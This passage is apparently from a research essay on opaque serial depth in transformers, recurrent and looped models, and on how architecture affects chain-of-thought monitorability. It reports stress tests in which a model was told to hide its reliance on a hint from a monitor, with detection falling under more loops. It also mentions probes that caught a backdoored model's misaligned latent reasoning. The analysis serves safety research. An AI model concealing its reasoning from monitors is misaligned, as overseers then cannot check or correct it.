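which is again a single linear update. A circuit can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. For 2,048 tokens this takes 11 rounds. Mamba usually processes tokens one at a time when it writes, but that doesn't matter for the depth, since the shallower circuit computes the same function.

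A nonlinearity between the steps, such as tanh, prevents two updates from merging into one of the same form, so the circuit generally has to process the tokens in order.

The table compares the bounds, without constant factors, for a model with 64 layers and a width of 2,560. The formulas come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, except the one for linear recurrence, which follows from the merging argument. L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the width. Logarithms are base 2 and rounded up.

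| Architecture | Formula | 2,048 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log T + log D) | 1,472 | 2,048 |
| Diagonal linear recurrence (Mamba) | L(log T + log D) | 1,472 | 2,048 |
| Nonlinear recurrence | (L + T) log D | 25,344 | 12.6 million |
| Transformer with 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 L(log T + log D) | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |

The model in the last row feeds its final hidden vector back into its first layer instead of writing a token. Mamba does not do this. Each layer's state passes only to the same layer at the next token, so a result from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the text.

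Where the first two rows have equal entries, the depths can still differ because the omitted constants differ. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) classifies Mamba and DeltaNet as architectures that raise the depth moderately, DeltaNet somewhat more than Mamba. DeltaNet's updates mix the numbers in the state, so combining two updates requires matrix multiplication. The open model Kimi-K3, which uses Kimi Delta Attention, has a markedly higher depth per layer than standard transformers.

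Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning for this reason, but probably less concerning than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. This seems right, because the additional steps only combine linear updates. They may help a model keep track of cups as they are rearranged, but they don't give it more passes through its layers in which to plan.

Depth is only a rough measure of reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from repeatedly normalising small sets of 16 numbers, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. Bounds on depth also depend on the counting rules, so only bounds calculated under the same rules are comparable. Gemma 3 1B has a bound of 4,490 under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules and 1,954 under those of Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more complex operations in a single step.

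### A single nonlinear layer

The difference between linear and nonlinear recurrence could soon matter in practice. When Mishra and colleagues replaced one recurrent layer of an existing hybrid with their nonlinear M²RNN layer, accuracy improved about as much as in a hybrid built around such layers, and training speed changed little. This gives developers a reason to add one, and a single nonlinear layer is enough to make the bound grow in proportion to the length of the text.

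This wouldn't let the model reason freely for a million steps. If only one layer is nonlinear, the long path runs along that layer, which applies the same kind of update at every token. The other layers can't use their later results to revise its state between steps.

The computation may also be less serial than the bound suggests. Mishra and colleagues describe methods that solve all the steps of a nonlinear recurrence together by successive approximation. If a few rounds of approximation were enough for a trained model, its recurrence would have little hidden depth in practice. But the number of rounds needed isn't known before the run, and each round takes a lot of computation.

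### Recurrence over depth

The public dispute about "recurrent" models in September 2026 concerned reports of "recurrent depth" (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*), not state-space layers. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), *The Information* had reported that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

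A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends each token through the same layers several times, so the upper layers' results return to the lower ones before the model outputs anything. Four passes through the whole stack give four times the depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that the increase can be far greater if the passes share a KV cache, because the depth then grows with the number of tokens.

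OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company's frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4. They also note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, but that the cause is unclear.

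In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) directly tested the effect of looping. They gave a model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and had a monitor check whether the chain of thought disclosed that the model had relied on it. In the stress tests, they also told the model to hide that reliance. The Ouro models normally use four loops, and the researchers increased this to eight. The table shows the 1.4-billion-parameter model's monitorability scores in the stress tests, in percent.

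| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

The five other tasks showed no similar decline. Worse task performance didn't explain the drops, but eight loops is twice the model's default, so the model may have been working in an unfamiliar way. The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. More hidden depth can therefore make concealment easier in some cases, but not in all.

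Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues base the corresponding claims about state-space models on counting operations, not on experiments with monitors. The same hint test would work on a hybrid and a transformer trained on the same data. Adding a third model with one nonlinear recurrent layer would make the test more informative, since the depth argument predicts a larger difference for that model.

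### Could a readable state count as a written step?

Opaque serial depth depends on what counts as interpretable, so better tools could in principle reduce it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) illustrates this with a model that revises a whole passage over up to 48 steps, passing vectors as well as tokens between steps. The model's opaque serial depth is only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B if these intermediate results count as interpretable, but it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps if they don't.

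Brown-Cohen and colleagues would allow such a reclassification if people could answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate state alone. Current lenses for recurrent states fall well short of that standard. Wang and Reid's lens often recovers a known concept in Mamba-2, but people can rarely tell from a list of likely words how the model got from one concept to the next.

Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter rule. Only outputs that start out as human-understandable data, such as text, code or images, can interrupt an opaque path, however well researchers can decode the rest. They doubt that tools for reading internals can fully replace the chain of thought, and expect these tools to become less effective as models grow. Their rule is useful because a developer can apply it before training, but it doesn't account for progress in interpretability.

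Monitors may be able to use internal states that a model doesn't write out. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes translating recurrent activations into text that a monitor could read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee in which probes on a model's latent reasoning detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked aligned. But that model had a planted backdoor, which may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that develops during training. The experiment also probed latent reasoning steps, not the state of an SSM.

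### Better predictions, less written reasoning

An architecture can reduce monitorability without adding much depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models solve more problems without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) argues from similar evidence that developers should publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in their own models.

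This matters for hybrids because developers choose recurrent layers partly for how well they predict text. At seven billion parameters, for example, hybrids built around M²RNN layers had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than comparable Gated DeltaNet hybrids. Such a model might do more reasoning without writing it out because it has greater serial depth, because it predicts text better, or both. Comparing models with equal perplexity but different recurrent layers would help separate these explanations.
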